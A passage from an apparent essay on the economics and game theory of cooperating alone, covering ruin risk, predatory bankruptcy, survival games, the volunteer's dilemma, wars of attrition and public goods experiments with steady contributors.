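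To see why, consider a coin-tossing version in which the reserve rises by 1 with probability 55% and falls by 1 with probability 45%, for an average gain of 0.1 per toss. Let r be the chance that the reserve ever falls to one unit below its present level. Either it falls at once, or it rises first and then has to lose two units, so r = 0.45 + 0.55r². The relevant solution is r = 9/11, or about 82%. A player with 6 in reserve has to lose six units in this way to be ruined, so the chance of ruin is (9/11)⁶, again about 30%.

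| Average surplus m | Volatility s | Reserve W | Chance of eventual ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 55% |

Doubling the reserve or the average surplus, m, squares the probability of ruin, making it smaller. Doubling the swings in the surplus raises that probability more than halving the reserve or the average surplus does. Doubling the average surplus and the swings together raises it as much as halving the reserve. If average income only just covers cost, so that m is zero, ruin is eventually certain.

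Suppose the player in the first row pays 1 a round to cooperate. If it defected and kept that money, its average surplus would be 1.1 and its chance of ruin about two in a million. Almost all of its risk therefore comes from cooperating, even though it can afford to do so on average. The risk is highest early on, with about a 19% chance of failing in the first 50 rounds and another 6% in the next 50, because most players that survive the first 50 have built up their reserves. If bad luck cuts the reserve from 6 to 3, the chance of ruin rises to 55%. The player may then do well to suspend cooperation and rebuild its reserve, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival.

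In *Dynamical Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gibaud (2019) proves related results for a population. Individuals wander over a grid, play a prisoner's dilemma with those they meet, add the payoffs to their wealth and die when it runs out. In a simplified version without the grid, a cooperator that gains on average has some chance of never going broke, but it can still go broke. On the grid, if there is at least one defector at the start and the loss from meeting a defector is large enough relative to the reward for mutual cooperation, all the cooperators eventually die, whatever their starting wealth.

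### When a rival gains from ruin

Mathematicians have long studied contests in which the only aim is to ruin the opponent. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Game of survival* traces them to the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players repeat the same game, their fortunes change with the results, and the first to run out of money loses. Rubinstein and Rosenthal's *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (1984) brings this aim into the theory of repeated games. According to Beviá and colleagues, the paper assumes that players do not discount the future and that each considers the other's ruin the best outcome and its own the worst, and it describes some of the resulting equilibria. A rival with such preferences would want a sole cooperator ruined even if that brought the rival no money.

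*Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989) models two firms playing a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time. Each tries to maximise the discounted value of its dividends, which it can pay only when it has enough capital. A firm whose capital falls below zero is ruined, and a new one immediately takes its place. Ruining a rival may gain a firm nothing, since the newcomer may be harder to deal with. But a firm close to ruin has little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes it an attractive target. A rival may therefore attack a sole cooperator before its reserve is gone, because it expects the cooperator to turn aggressive. *Dynamic Contests With Bankruptcy* (2015) finds a similar "despair effect" in a two-period contest, where relatively poor players borrow to compete now at the risk of bankruptcy later, provided they don't care much about the future.

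Beviá and colleagues ask when one firm can profitably bankrupt another. In their model, two firms choose how much to produce in each period. The firms cannot save profits, and a firm that makes a loss in any period leaves for good. A pair of outputs is bankruptcy-free if neither firm makes a loss and neither could force a loss on the other without making one itself.

If each firm has a constant cost per unit and one firm's cost is lower, no pair of outputs with both firms producing is bankruptcy-free. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary competition gives the low-cost firm an output of 3 and a profit of 9, and the high-cost firm an output of 1 and a profit of 1. If the low-cost firm raises its output to just over 4, the price drops below its rival's unit cost. The low-cost firm still earns nearly 8 that period. Its rival then exits, and it earns 12.25 per period as a monopolist. It gives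 up about 1 now to gain 3.25 in every later period, which is worthwhile if δ is above roughly 0.235. A firm that pays for something its rival skips has the higher cost, so it is the one at risk of bankruptcy.

Above that cut-off, there is no equilibrium in which each firm keeps its output constant for as long as both survive. Instead, the firms vary their outputs at random, and the efficient firm sometimes produces enough to ruin the other. In the published version, Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2020) add that the weaker firm faces this danger in every period, so it almost surely leaves in the end. If both firms' average costs rise with output, sufficiently patient firms can still cooperate, sustaining any bankruptcy-free outputs that give each more than it could guarantee itself. A lasting arrangement between patient firms must therefore leave neither able to ruin the other. The model can show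 when a rival would want to ruin a sole cooperator, but not how long a reserve would protect that cooperator, because its firms have no savings.

In Wiseman's model, each firm's financial strength rises and falls at random. Any firm can start a price war at any time, and the war ends only when that firm or its rivals are bankrupt. The stronger firm is more likely to win. The weaker firm would promise a large share of its future profits in exchange for peace, but it would no longer want to pay if it later became the stronger one. The stronger firm foresees this and attacks while it is ahead. Under certain conditions, including no new entry, patient firms therefore fight almost at once until at most one is left. One of Wiseman's historical examples is a price war between steamboat lines running between New Jersey and Manhattan in 1824–1826. Cornelius Vanderbilt's well-funded line at one point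 charged nothing and served a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed.

Many industries nevertheless keep several firms for a long time. Wiseman attributes this to impatience or to the threat of entry, since a newcomer might take on one surviving firm but would hesitate to fight several. A price war also eliminates a firm only if bankruptcy closes it, which it usually does. Beviá and colleagues cite survival rates after bankruptcy of 18% in the United States, 20% in Britain and 6% in France. But in the 1880s American courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices, so a price war could not get rid of them.

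### When the survivor needs its partner

A rival has no motive to drive the cooperator out of business if it would earn no more alone. In one of Wiseman's examples, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street and customers prefer the nearer one. Each shop can earn as much by serving its own half of the street as it could if the other closed.

*A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) describes two individuals who face a hazard, such as a cold night or a predator, a fixed number of times. Each player's chance of surviving a step depends on both players' behaviour, and if one dies, the other must face the remaining steps alone. The only payoff is to be alive at the end. A partner's death can leave the survivor much worse off, which makes these games nearly the reverse of the older games of survival, where a player wins by ruining its opponent.

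In their main worked example, two cooperators each survive a step with probability 80% and two defectors with probability 70%. If only one cooperates, it survives with probability 60% and the defector with 90%. A player left alone has a 30% chance. A single step is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. These are the chances of surviving the whole game, worked out from their formulas:

| Steps | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
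|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 56% | 59% | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 37% | 35% | 19% | 22% |
| 4 | 24% | 20% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 6% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

At three and four steps, cooperating is better if the partner cooperates too and worse if it defects. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. From five steps on, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Over six steps, a sole cooperator has a 3.1% chance of surviving, which would fall to 2.8% if it defected too. Its defecting partner has a higher chance, 6%.

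Against a defector, cooperating lowers a player's own chance of surviving a step from 70% to 60% but raises the partner's from 70% to 90%, so the chance that both survive rises from 49% to 54%. The player's own risk matters more in a short game, but in a long one, a player that loses its partner early will almost certainly die, so keeping the partner alive becomes worth the extra risk.

If being alone is dangerous enough, a long game favours sole cooperation only when a cooperator and a defector are more likely to both survive a step than two defectors are. Wakeley and Nowak calculate that this holds for 40% of the possible prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation also beats the average of the temptation and sucker's payoffs (T and S). In the other 60%, a long game is a stag hunt and a sole cooperator would do better to defect.

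They also turn the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 into survival chances of 94%, 95%, 97% and 99% per step. If a lone player's chance is 90%, their formulas imply that cooperating with a defector is better than defecting in games of at least 15 steps. Against a cooperator, defecting remains better until the game has 38 steps. Between those lengths, each player does best to do the opposite of its partner, as in the hawk–dove game.

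A longer horizon thus gives firms more reason to ruin a rival, because they have longer to enjoy the monopoly, but it gives players in a survival game more reason to protect a partner, because they would have longer to face the danger alone. The difference depends on what happens to the survivor. If lone players survive well enough, a long survival game can favour defection even when cooperating is better in every single step.

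Wakeley and Nowak's players never change their behaviour. Salagnac and Wakeley (2021), in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, let them switch once from cooperating to defecting. When lone players do badly, the best reply to a partner who always cooperates is usually to defect for only a few steps at the end, however long the game is. With the survival chances in the table, the best reply is to defect only in the last step, when the player no longer needs its partner.

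## When paying alone is still worth it

A player in a long survival game may do better to cooperate with a defector than to defect, because it needs its partner to survive. Cooperating alone can also benefit the cooperator in other games. In the public goods game described earlier, each token in the pot returned half a token to its giver. If the organiser multiplied the pot by six instead of doubling it, each token would return one and a half. A player who gave 10 tokens while the other three gave nothing would then end with 15, compared with 10 if nobody gave. The other three would end with 25 each.

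When the payoff for cooperating alone (S) is higher than the payoff when everyone defects (P), the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a player can cooperate alone forever without acting against its own interest. The player doesn't need a chance of converting the others to justify the next round, and has no reason to stop even after fifty rounds without help.

With a multiplier of six, each of the four players does best by giving everything, whatever the others do. Many shared benefits work differently, because one contribution is enough and a second adds nothing. If a street loses power, for example, only one resident needs to call the electricity company. Each player would contribute if nobody else did, but would rather leave it to someone else, so the benefit may arrive late or never.

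### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a simple game. Each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay a cost c. If at least one pays, everybody receives b, which is larger than c. If nobody pays, everybody gets nothing. With c = 1 and b = 4, a player who pays gets 3 for certain, while one who refuses gets 4 if somebody else pays and 0 otherwise. Paying is therefore the better choice only when nobody else pays.

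If the players do not randomise, exactly one of them pays in every equilibrium. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, notes this for its three-player version. Any of the n players could be the one who pays, and Diekmann (1993) points out that they usually cannot settle on who it is without some way to coordinate. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* applies the game to a group robbed by a thief. One member can recover everyone's money by paying to punish the thief, but the group may lose the money while each member waits for another to act.

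Players who are all alike and cannot coordinate may each leave the choice to chance. Suppose each refuses with probability p. Refusing pays b unless all n − 1 others refuse too, so on average it is worth b(1 − pⁿ⁻¹), while paying is worth b − c. A player will randomise only if these are equal, which requires

p = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

With c = 1, b = 4 and three players, p is the square root of 1/4, so each player refuses half the time. One time in eight, all three refuse and lose the benefit, even though any of them would have gained by paying for it alone. Each player's average payoff is 3, the same as it would get by always paying, so the chance of a free ride doesn't raise the average payoff.

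| Players | Chance that each refuses | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 25% |

Larger groups do worse in this equilibrium. *Let George Do It* connects the result to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. Real groups seem to do better. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, contrary to the prediction. Random noise in the players' choices can explain the difference, probably because a large group needs only one person to volunteer on impulse. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), other experiments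 have also typically failed to find that larger groups are more likely to end up without a volunteer.

Visible differences between the players can help too. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* argues that bystanders are less likely to leave the job to one another when they can see whose costs are lowest or who stands to gain most. Przepiorka (2021) reports that when the game repeats, equal players come to take turns, but a player with a lower cost comes to volunteer alone and earns less than the others. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, Kloosterman and Mago (2023) found less regular behaviour in pairs. Players usually took turns when costs were equal, but their behaviour varied widely when the same player had the lower cost throughout.

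### Waiting for somebody else to pay

If players can wait and watch one another, the question becomes when somebody will pay. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each player tries to outlast the others. Suppose either of two players can pay K once, at any time, to secure something worth v to each of them, with v greater than K. Both discount the future at a rate r per period; r = 0.05 corresponds to a δ of about 0.95.

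A player who waits a little longer may escape the cost, but if the other doesn't pay in the meantime, it has delayed its own net gain of v − K. If the other gives in at a rate λ per period, waiting saves λK per period on average and costs r(v − K). Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, builds a more general model on the same comparison. Both players are willing to randomise over when to pay only if the saving equals the cost, so each gives in at the rate

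λ = r(v − K)/K.

With v = 3, K = 1 and r = 0.05, each player pays at a rate of 10% per period. Their combined rate is 20%, so one of them pays after five periods on average, and the chance that both are still waiting after ten is 14%. Each player's average payoff is 2, the same as if it had paid at once. If one of them had paid at once, their combined payoff would have been 5 instead of 4, so the delay lowers it by 1, as much as the payment itself.

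With more players, any player's opponents must still give in at a combined rate of 10%, so each individual gives in more slowly. The average wait rises from 5 periods with two players to 6.7 with three, and approaches 10 in a large group. As with a constant conversion chance, the time already spent waiting makes no difference.

This equilibrium poorly predicts who gives in when the players differ, because each player's rate of giving in has to keep the other indifferent between giving in and waiting. If v rises to 5 for one player only, the other must give in at a rate of 20% per period while the first continues at 10%. The player with more to gain is then less likely to give in. In other equilibria, one player gives in immediately and the other never does. Levin (2004) calls these outcomes efficient in the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, because the players waste nothing on waiting, but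 the basic model doesn't determine which player gives in.

### Who pays, and when

In *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (1984), Bliss and Nalebuff assume that each player knows its own cost but not the others'. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost ends up paying, as Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) summarise the result in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*. Suppose v = 3 and r = 0.05 as before, and each of two players has a cost that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. When both follow the same rule, a player with a cost of 0.5 waits up to 0.6 periods before paying, one with a cost of 1 up to 3.4, and one with a cost of 1.5 up to 13.9.

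Each period without a payment is evidence that the other player's cost is high. A player therefore grows less hopeful that the other will pay, and eventually makes the payment. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, losing hope that the other will cooperate makes a sole cooperator stop cooperating.

Some delay remains even in very large groups. If everyone values the benefit equally, the share of its value lost to waiting approaches the lowest possible cost divided by that value. With a lowest cost of 1 and a value of 3, a third is lost, but if some players' costs can be close to zero, hardly anything is. Li extends the analysis to players who differ in ways the others know about. If the others believe a player is likely to value the benefit highly, they wait longer for that player to pay. That player therefore pays sooner than one who values the benefit just as much but whom the others expect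 to value it less.

Bilodeau and Slivinski instead assume that every player knows everyone's costs and benefits. If the game can go on forever, any player might be the one who pays. If all the others will never pay, the remaining player does best to pay at once, even if it gains the least.

A finite horizon removes this ambiguity. A professor who is about to retire, for example, gains little from taking on a department's chores. If paying involves a one-off cost, each player has a last date at which it would still be worth it. For a player with horizon H, a one-off cost f and a gain of g per period after any continuing costs up to the horizon, that date is

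H − (1/r) ln[B/(B−1)], where B = g/(rf).

With a discount rate of 0.05, a one-off cost of 5 and a horizon of 20 periods, paying alone is worth it until date 14.2 for a player who gains 1 per period, and until 6.1 for a second player who gains 0.5. After 6.1 the second player will never pay, so the first should pay immediately if nobody has yet. The second therefore prefers to wait just before 6.1, and the first, foreseeing this, gains nothing by waiting either. The same reasoning carries back to the start, so the player with the later date pays at once and the other never pays.

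Other things being equal, the player who pays is thus the one with the most to gain relative to its cost, or with the longest time to enjoy the benefit. Bilodeau and Slivinski add that the most impatient player volunteers, which holds only if B stays the same. If the gain per period and the one-off cost stay the same instead, impatience makes future gains worth less, so raising the first player's r to 0.1 moves its last date from 14.2 to 13.1.

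In the model, it makes no difference who would do the job best, as long as each player would rather leave it to anyone else than do it. But a player who strongly dislikes how a rival would do the job may hurry to take it on. *Volunteering a Public Service*, a laboratory test, found that subjects did not treat the predicted outcome as the obvious way to play. The prediction depends on the same long chain of backward reasoning that people fail to follow in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

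A deadline can also make players delay. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) presents a model in which chance picks one of two players to pay if neither has volunteered by a set time. Waiting costs each player 1 per unit of time. A player who would pay 6 to volunteer won't do so in the last three units, because they prefer an even chance of escaping the payment. If the deadline is close, a player may choose not to find out what volunteering would cost them, since learning that the cost is low could lead them to pay at once.

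### When the cost continues

Some benefits last only as long as somebody keeps paying. Suppose a provider pays 1 every round for something worth 3 a round to each player. It nets 2 a round and the others get 3 each, but if it stopped and nobody replaced it, everyone would get nothing. Judged by its own payoffs, the provider should continue as long as its benefit exceeds its cost. If the cost grows by 8% a round, it pays 2.94 in round 15 and would have to pay 3.17 in round 16, so it stops after round 15. From then on, the payoff for cooperating alone (S) is below the payoff when everyone defects (P), and only the hope that others will share the cost could justify continuing. The provider may have to stop sooner if the benefit, such as cleaner air, doesn't replenish the reserve that pays for it.

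The provider may also quit while it is still gaining, to get another player to take over. It loses 2 in each round without the service. If somebody else takes over for good from the next round, it saves 1 in every later round, which at δ = 0.95 is worth 19 today. Refusing for a round is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a takeover is at least 2/19, or about 10.5%. That is close to the 10% rate in the war of attrition because the provider makes nearly the same comparison.

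Quitting becomes more attractive as the provider gives up more each round. If it gives up 2 of its 3, it loses 1 for each round it refuses and saves 2 a round if the other player takes over, so the required chance of a takeover drops to 2.6%. These are the payoffs of the earlier learning example with the roles reversed, so a provider with the same initial doubts about the other player should refuse for up to nine rounds, then resume providing if the other player hasn't taken over.

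The others have reason to doubt a threat to quit, since they know that the provider loses by staying away, and they may wait for it to return. Bilodeau and Slivinski's game ends when somebody volunteers, so it does not cover quitting directly, but its results suggest when quitting could work. With an infinite horizon, any player could end up paying, so another may take over. With a finite horizon, the player for whom paying alone stays worthwhile longest ends up paying, and if that is the present provider, quitting only interrupts the service. Nobody will take over if no other player gains enough to pay alone.

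### Testing a real case

A real sole cooperator gains enough by itself if it is better off cooperating alone than it would be if nobody cooperated. In that case it can continue indefinitely, and if it stops, the others' refusal does not explain why. More likely, its own costs or benefits changed, its reserve ran out, or it is trying to make somebody else take over. If cooperating alone leaves it worse off, it is relying on the others to follow, and it should stop once they become too unlikely to join.

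Whether cooperating alone is worth it depends on how much one player can achieve alone, which may be little even if the shared benefit is large. In the three-player example with b = 4 and c = 1, suppose that two players have to cooperate before anybody benefits. A lone cooperator then loses 1 and gets nothing, although everybody would gain if two cooperated. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* argues that many conflicts that researchers model as prisoner's dilemmas are really volunteer's dilemmas, in which some number of players must act. For an AI developer, for example, pausing alone is worth it only if the pause makes that developer sufficiently safer while its rivals carry on.

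The comparison also has to include any harm from falling behind. The provider that pays 1 of its 3 each round is better off than it would be without the service, but it earns 1 a round less than the others. If it eventually loses customers or security because of that gap, the expected loss lowers S and may bring S below P.

Li discusses a case in which the cooperating player's own gain seems to have changed. In October 2011, attackers killed all 13 crew members of two Chinese cargo ships on the Mekong, in a drug-trafficking region on the borders of Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. The region's disorder had not directly concerned China before, but China then took the lead in setting up joint river patrols. Li suggests that the attack made security more valuable to China than to any other country, which in the model makes China act first. Li also quotes a newspaper report that described the patrols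 as part of Beijing's growing role in regional security, which would be a further gain for China alone.

What a player says about its motives for cooperating alone is weak evidence. A player that others believe gains a lot ends up cooperating sooner, so it has reason to understate its gain. Its behaviour is more informative. A player that gains enough to justify cooperating alone should continue after the others have clearly refused, and one that stopped to shift the burden should resume if nobody takes over.

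## Experiments with people who keep cooperating

Researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, so they can tell whether a player who cooperates alone ends up better or worse off. Some participants keep cooperating even when it leaves them worse off in the short run. Researchers can then see whether one person's persistence leads others to cooperate, and whether they do so often enough to make up for those losses.

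### Why contributions decline

Groups in public goods games usually start by giving a good part of what they have, then give less as the game goes on. The standard explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do, while a smaller number are free riders, who give little or nothing whatever others do. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes an early experiment that classed about half of its subjects as conditional cooperators and a third as free riders, and many later studies have found similar results.

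A small example shows how this mixture produces a decline. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens per round. Three are conditional cooperators who give all 10 in the first round and then match the average that the other three players gave in the previous round. The fourth always gives nothing. Each conditional cooperator sees an average of 6.7 in the first round, so each gives 6.7 in the second, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. Contributions fall towards zero, although three of the four players would have kept giving everything if the fourth had done the same.

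If one of the three is instead a steady contributor, who gives 10 every round whatever the others do, the other two still reduce their contributions, but only to 5. If the pot doubles, the steady contributor ends each round with 10, the same as if nobody gave. The conditional cooperators end with 15 each and the free rider with 20. A steady contributor can therefore stop the decline, but whether it gains depends on how much the pot is multiplied and how many free riders there are.

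In *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics* (Houser and Kurzban, 2003), 84 subjects played in groups of four, and each token in the pot returned half a token to every member. After everyone had made an initial contribution, the players took turns to see the group's total and revise their own contribution, until the game ended at random. Average contributions fell from 60% of the players' tokens to about 35%. Houser and Kurzban classed 63% of the subjects as conditional cooperators and 20% as free riders, based on how each person's contributions varied with those of the others. Groups differed widely. One group's total fell from about 150 tokens to nothing, while another group gave everything from the fifth move to the end. A single number summarising the members' cooperativeness predicted well how a group's contributions changed during the game.

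The decline also fits the earlier account of a player who expects less after each failed round. In the control group of *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, participants expected an average contribution of 6.18 in the first round, but the actual average was 4.93. By the tenth round they expected 3.11 and gave 3.14.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* argues that many people give at first because they misunderstand the game, then learn from their own earnings that keeping the money pays better. Contributions in that study fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others gave, and most players showed signs of confusion even when grouped with computers. Self-interested learning and conditional cooperation could both contribute to the decline.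 Houser and Kurzban cite an estimate by Andreoni that the interaction between free riders and other players accounts for about half of the decline. A steady contributor's example can reassure a conditional cooperator, but it gives little reason to contribute to someone who is learning that free riding pays.

### People who contribute every round

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, looked for steady contributors in two existing data sets and then ran two new experiments. All four studies used groups of four and a known last round. In Studies 1, 3 and 4, each player received 60 units per round (60 cents in Study 1) and could keep them all or contribute them all. Each contribution paid 40 units to every member, including the contributor. A lone contributor got 40, compared with 60 if nobody contributed, but if one other member also contributed, both contributors got 80. A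 steady contributor would earn more than if everyone defected, as long as the other three together contributed more than once every two rounds.

| Study | Steady contributors | Others' contributions, with and without a steady contributor | Steady contributor's earnings, compared with members of groups without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 among the 140 places in 35 groups | 1.96 and 1.34 of the last 4 rounds | $7.45 and $5.93 |
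| 2 | 19 of 108 students | 3.34 and 1.62 of the last 6 rounds | 57% more with a high return, 11% more with a low one |
| 3 | Placed by the researchers | 9.50 and 6.95 of the last 16 rounds | 2,315 and 2,195 units |
| 4, PhD student | Placed by the researchers | 12.33 and 4.00 of the last 16 rounds | 2,633 and 1,806 units |
| 4, secretary | Placed by the researchers | 9.73 and 4.00 of the last 16 rounds | 2,312 and 1,806 units |

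Steady contributors were a minority but not rare, even though many participants in the first two studies were economics students. In Study 2, students made a decision about every three days for a month and could contribute any part of their tokens. Weber and Murnighan counted students as steady contributors if they gave something in all ten rounds. This was 32.5% of students when each token returned 0.75 to every group member, and 8.8% when it returned 0.30. With the low return, a steady contributor's groupmates gave more often but did not give larger amounts overall. Steady contributors thus seem to be rarer, and to achieve less, when cooperating alone costs more.

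In Studies 3 and 4, the steady contributor was a confederate, someone who followed the researchers' instructions and contributed in all twenty rounds. The confederate in Study 3 earned slightly more than members of the control groups, though the difference could have been due to chance. The confederate also earned nearly twice the 1,200 units each player would have had if nobody had contributed, but the other group members earned even more, about 2,760 each. A steady contributor can never earn more than the rest of the group, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and the others keep whatever they do not give.

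Weber and Murnighan think that steady contributors influence others by making cooperation look like the group's norm. In Study 4, people in groups with a confederate reported stronger cooperative norms, although they answered after playing, so their own choices may have shaped their answers. The other players gave the confederate little credit. When they believed that the confederate was a part-time secretary, they all ranked that person as the group's least influential member. A confederate described as a PhD student received more credit and had a larger effect.

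These results come from experiments with groups, but in the two-player experiments that Weber and Murnighan review, people tended to exploit a partner who always cooperated, as the objection to endurance predicts.

### Do steady contributors cause cooperation?

Studies 1 and 2 cannot settle this, because cooperative groups may themselves produce steady contributors. A conditional cooperator whose groupmates all contribute will also contribute in every round, and cannot be distinguished from someone who would have done so regardless. One group in Study 1 had three steady contributors among its four members. The definition also leaves out people who tried and gave up. Someone who stops after contributing alone for four rounds counts as an ordinary member, so the steady contributors are disproportionately people whose groups responded. Both effects make steady contribution look more successful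 than it is.

Placing a confederate in randomly chosen groups removes this problem if the analysis keeps all the groups. Weber and Murnighan dropped the most cooperative control groups, which exaggerates the effect of the confederate. In Study 3, they dropped a control group in which one member had contributed in each of the first eighteen rounds and the others had contributed in almost every round. In Study 4, steady contributors emerged in five of the nine control groups, and the comparison in the table uses only the other four.

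With those groups put back, the averages become roughly 9.5 contributions against 8.3 in Study 3, and 11.1 against 8.9 in Study 4. The differences are in the same direction but shrink from 2.6 to 1.2 and from about 7 to 2.2. Each contribution costs the giver 20 units and pays 40 to each groupmate. By these averages, contributing in all of the last sixteen rounds of Study 3 cost about 150 units more than contributing as often as an average control member, and the extra contributions from others returned about 140. In Study 4, the extra cost was also about 140, but the return was about 270. Steady contribution therefore roughly broke even in Study 3 and paid off in Study 4, though the original analyses of both included only 28 groups.

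Other researchers have used computer players, whose behaviour cannot depend on the group's. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, arranged 24 players in networks where each shared a pot with five neighbours for ten rounds. They set four of the players to contribute everything or nothing in every round. People next to a full contributor gave more than people in games without one, and people next to a player who gave nothing gave less, which is good evidence that the fixed players caused the difference. But people two steps away from full contributors gave no more than usual, and those with two full contributors as neighbours gave less than those with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free riding more tempting. A second steady contributor may therefore increase others' contributions by less than the first did, or even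 reduce them.

A steady contributor also raises the total amount that others see, so people might be responding to the amount rather than the steadiness. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Ripples in the pond*, separated the two. Each of their 108 participants played with three simulated groupmates who cooperated two-thirds of the time on average. For some participants, one groupmate contributed in every round and the other two contributed less often, which kept the average the same. These participants contributed in 6.5 of the last ten rounds, compared with 5.6 for the rest. They also contributed more after moving to a new group with no steady contributor, in 6.7 rounds compared with 5.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as small and preliminary, and say it needs larger replications. If the second result holds up, some of the benefit from a steady contributor goes to people it never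 meets, and that share does not offset what the contributor gives up.

### Twenty days of the prisoner's dilemma

People who play many games with a known last round may gradually learn the backward reasoning described earlier, and defect a little sooner each time. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) tested this over a month in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 113 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play twenty ten-round games a day on twenty consecutive weekdays, with a new anonymous partner for each game. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 7, 5, 3 and 1 points. The 94 people who finished played about 375 games each and earned $107 on average.

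During the first week, players began defecting earlier in the game. Many at first cooperated until their partner defected, then started defecting first in round 10, then in round 9, and in some cases in round 8 or 7. The pattern stopped changing from about the seventh day. By then 58 of the 94 players had shifted toward earlier defection, but the other 36, almost 40%, still cooperated until their partner defected. They did so in at least 80% of their games from the seventh day to the end. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators.

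This is the grim strategy, so resilient cooperators cooperate alone for only one round per game. But they take that loss repeatedly, because they start cooperating again with every new partner. If the partner defects first in round 9, the resilient cooperator ends the game with 44 points and the partner with 50. If the partner waits until round 10, they end with 46 and 52. If neither defects, each ends with 50. On every day after the first, the resilient cooperators earned clearly less than the other players.

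Their persistence nevertheless seems to have stopped the slide by making it worthwhile for others to defect later. If all the other players defect from the first round, someone who waits until round 10 gets 28 points against one of them, 2 fewer than by defecting from the start. Against a resilient cooperator, though, waiting brings 52 points instead of 34. The gain of 18 outweighs the loss of 2 if resilient cooperators make up more than 10% of the population. If they make up 40%, waiting until the last round is better than joining the others whenever the others start defecting in round 8 or earlier.

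Mao and colleagues reached similar figures with a learning model. They simulated 100 players. Some were resilient cooperators, and the rest estimated from experience how opponents behave and tended to choose the option with the highest payoff. Cooperation collapsed completely without resilient cooperators, but when they made up 40% of the players it was still stable after 4,000 games, ten times the length of the experiment. The threshold was about 10%, and above it the first defection came later as the share of resilient cooperators increased. In the experiment itself, the other players' first defection settled at an average of about round 8.2.

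The experiment tested only one share of resilient cooperators, the 40% that happened to be present, so the 10% threshold remains a prediction. The simulated resilient cooperators also never lose patience. Cooperation was unusually high from the start, at over 80% in the first round compared with a more typical 40% to 60%, perhaps because players could guess that they would meet the same people again. If the threshold is right, a session of about 50 people would need about five resilient cooperators, so a single one would have borne the cost of cooperating without changing the outcome.

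### Mistakes and motives

People who cooperate with a defector may hope to convert it, want to help it, or not have thought the matter through. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) reports an experiment in which the first two motives make no sense. Participants played 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer program, with payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15 points. They knew that the program followed the grim strategy, and the screen showed them its next move before they chose. Once a participant had defected, cooperating again in that game earned 15 points instead of 30, could not change the program's later moves, and helped nobody.

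Many participants made the error of cooperating after they had triggered permanent defection. Of 100 students who took part online, 52% did so at least once, as did 54% of 149 Mechanical Turk workers and about 60% of 101 students who played longer games in a laboratory. These choices made up 7.6%, 11.5% and 5.7%, respectively, of all choices after a game's first round. Between a quarter and a third of participants made the error in three or more of the thirteen games that lasted beyond one round. The error became less common with practice but never disappeared.

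Duffy and colleagues attribute most of this to inattention. In their model, people who only roughly understand the game fall back on habits from outside the laboratory. Participants in the online samples who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made the error less often, which fits this account. Some participants may instead have pressed the wrong button or wanted to check that the program behaved as described.

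A person who cooperates with a defector for a round or two may be making a mistake rather than following a strategy. But such mistakes are much too rare to explain people who avoided defecting first in nearly all of some 280 games. When Mao and colleagues asked players for their reasons, some mentioned the other person's welfare, some fairness or guilt, and some their own long-run interest, while others gave no reason beyond the rule they followed. Habit may also play a part. Two of the online students and eight of the Mechanical Turk workers in the robot experiment cooperated in every round of all 24 games, although defecting was the better policy in 16 of those games.

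In the robot experiment, most participants cooperated for a while in at least one game and then defected, even though the chance that the game would continue never changed. Duffy and colleagues think that many defected when they guessed that the round would be the last. A sole cooperator could easily mistake such a defection for a settled refusal to cooperate.

### Small losses and short games

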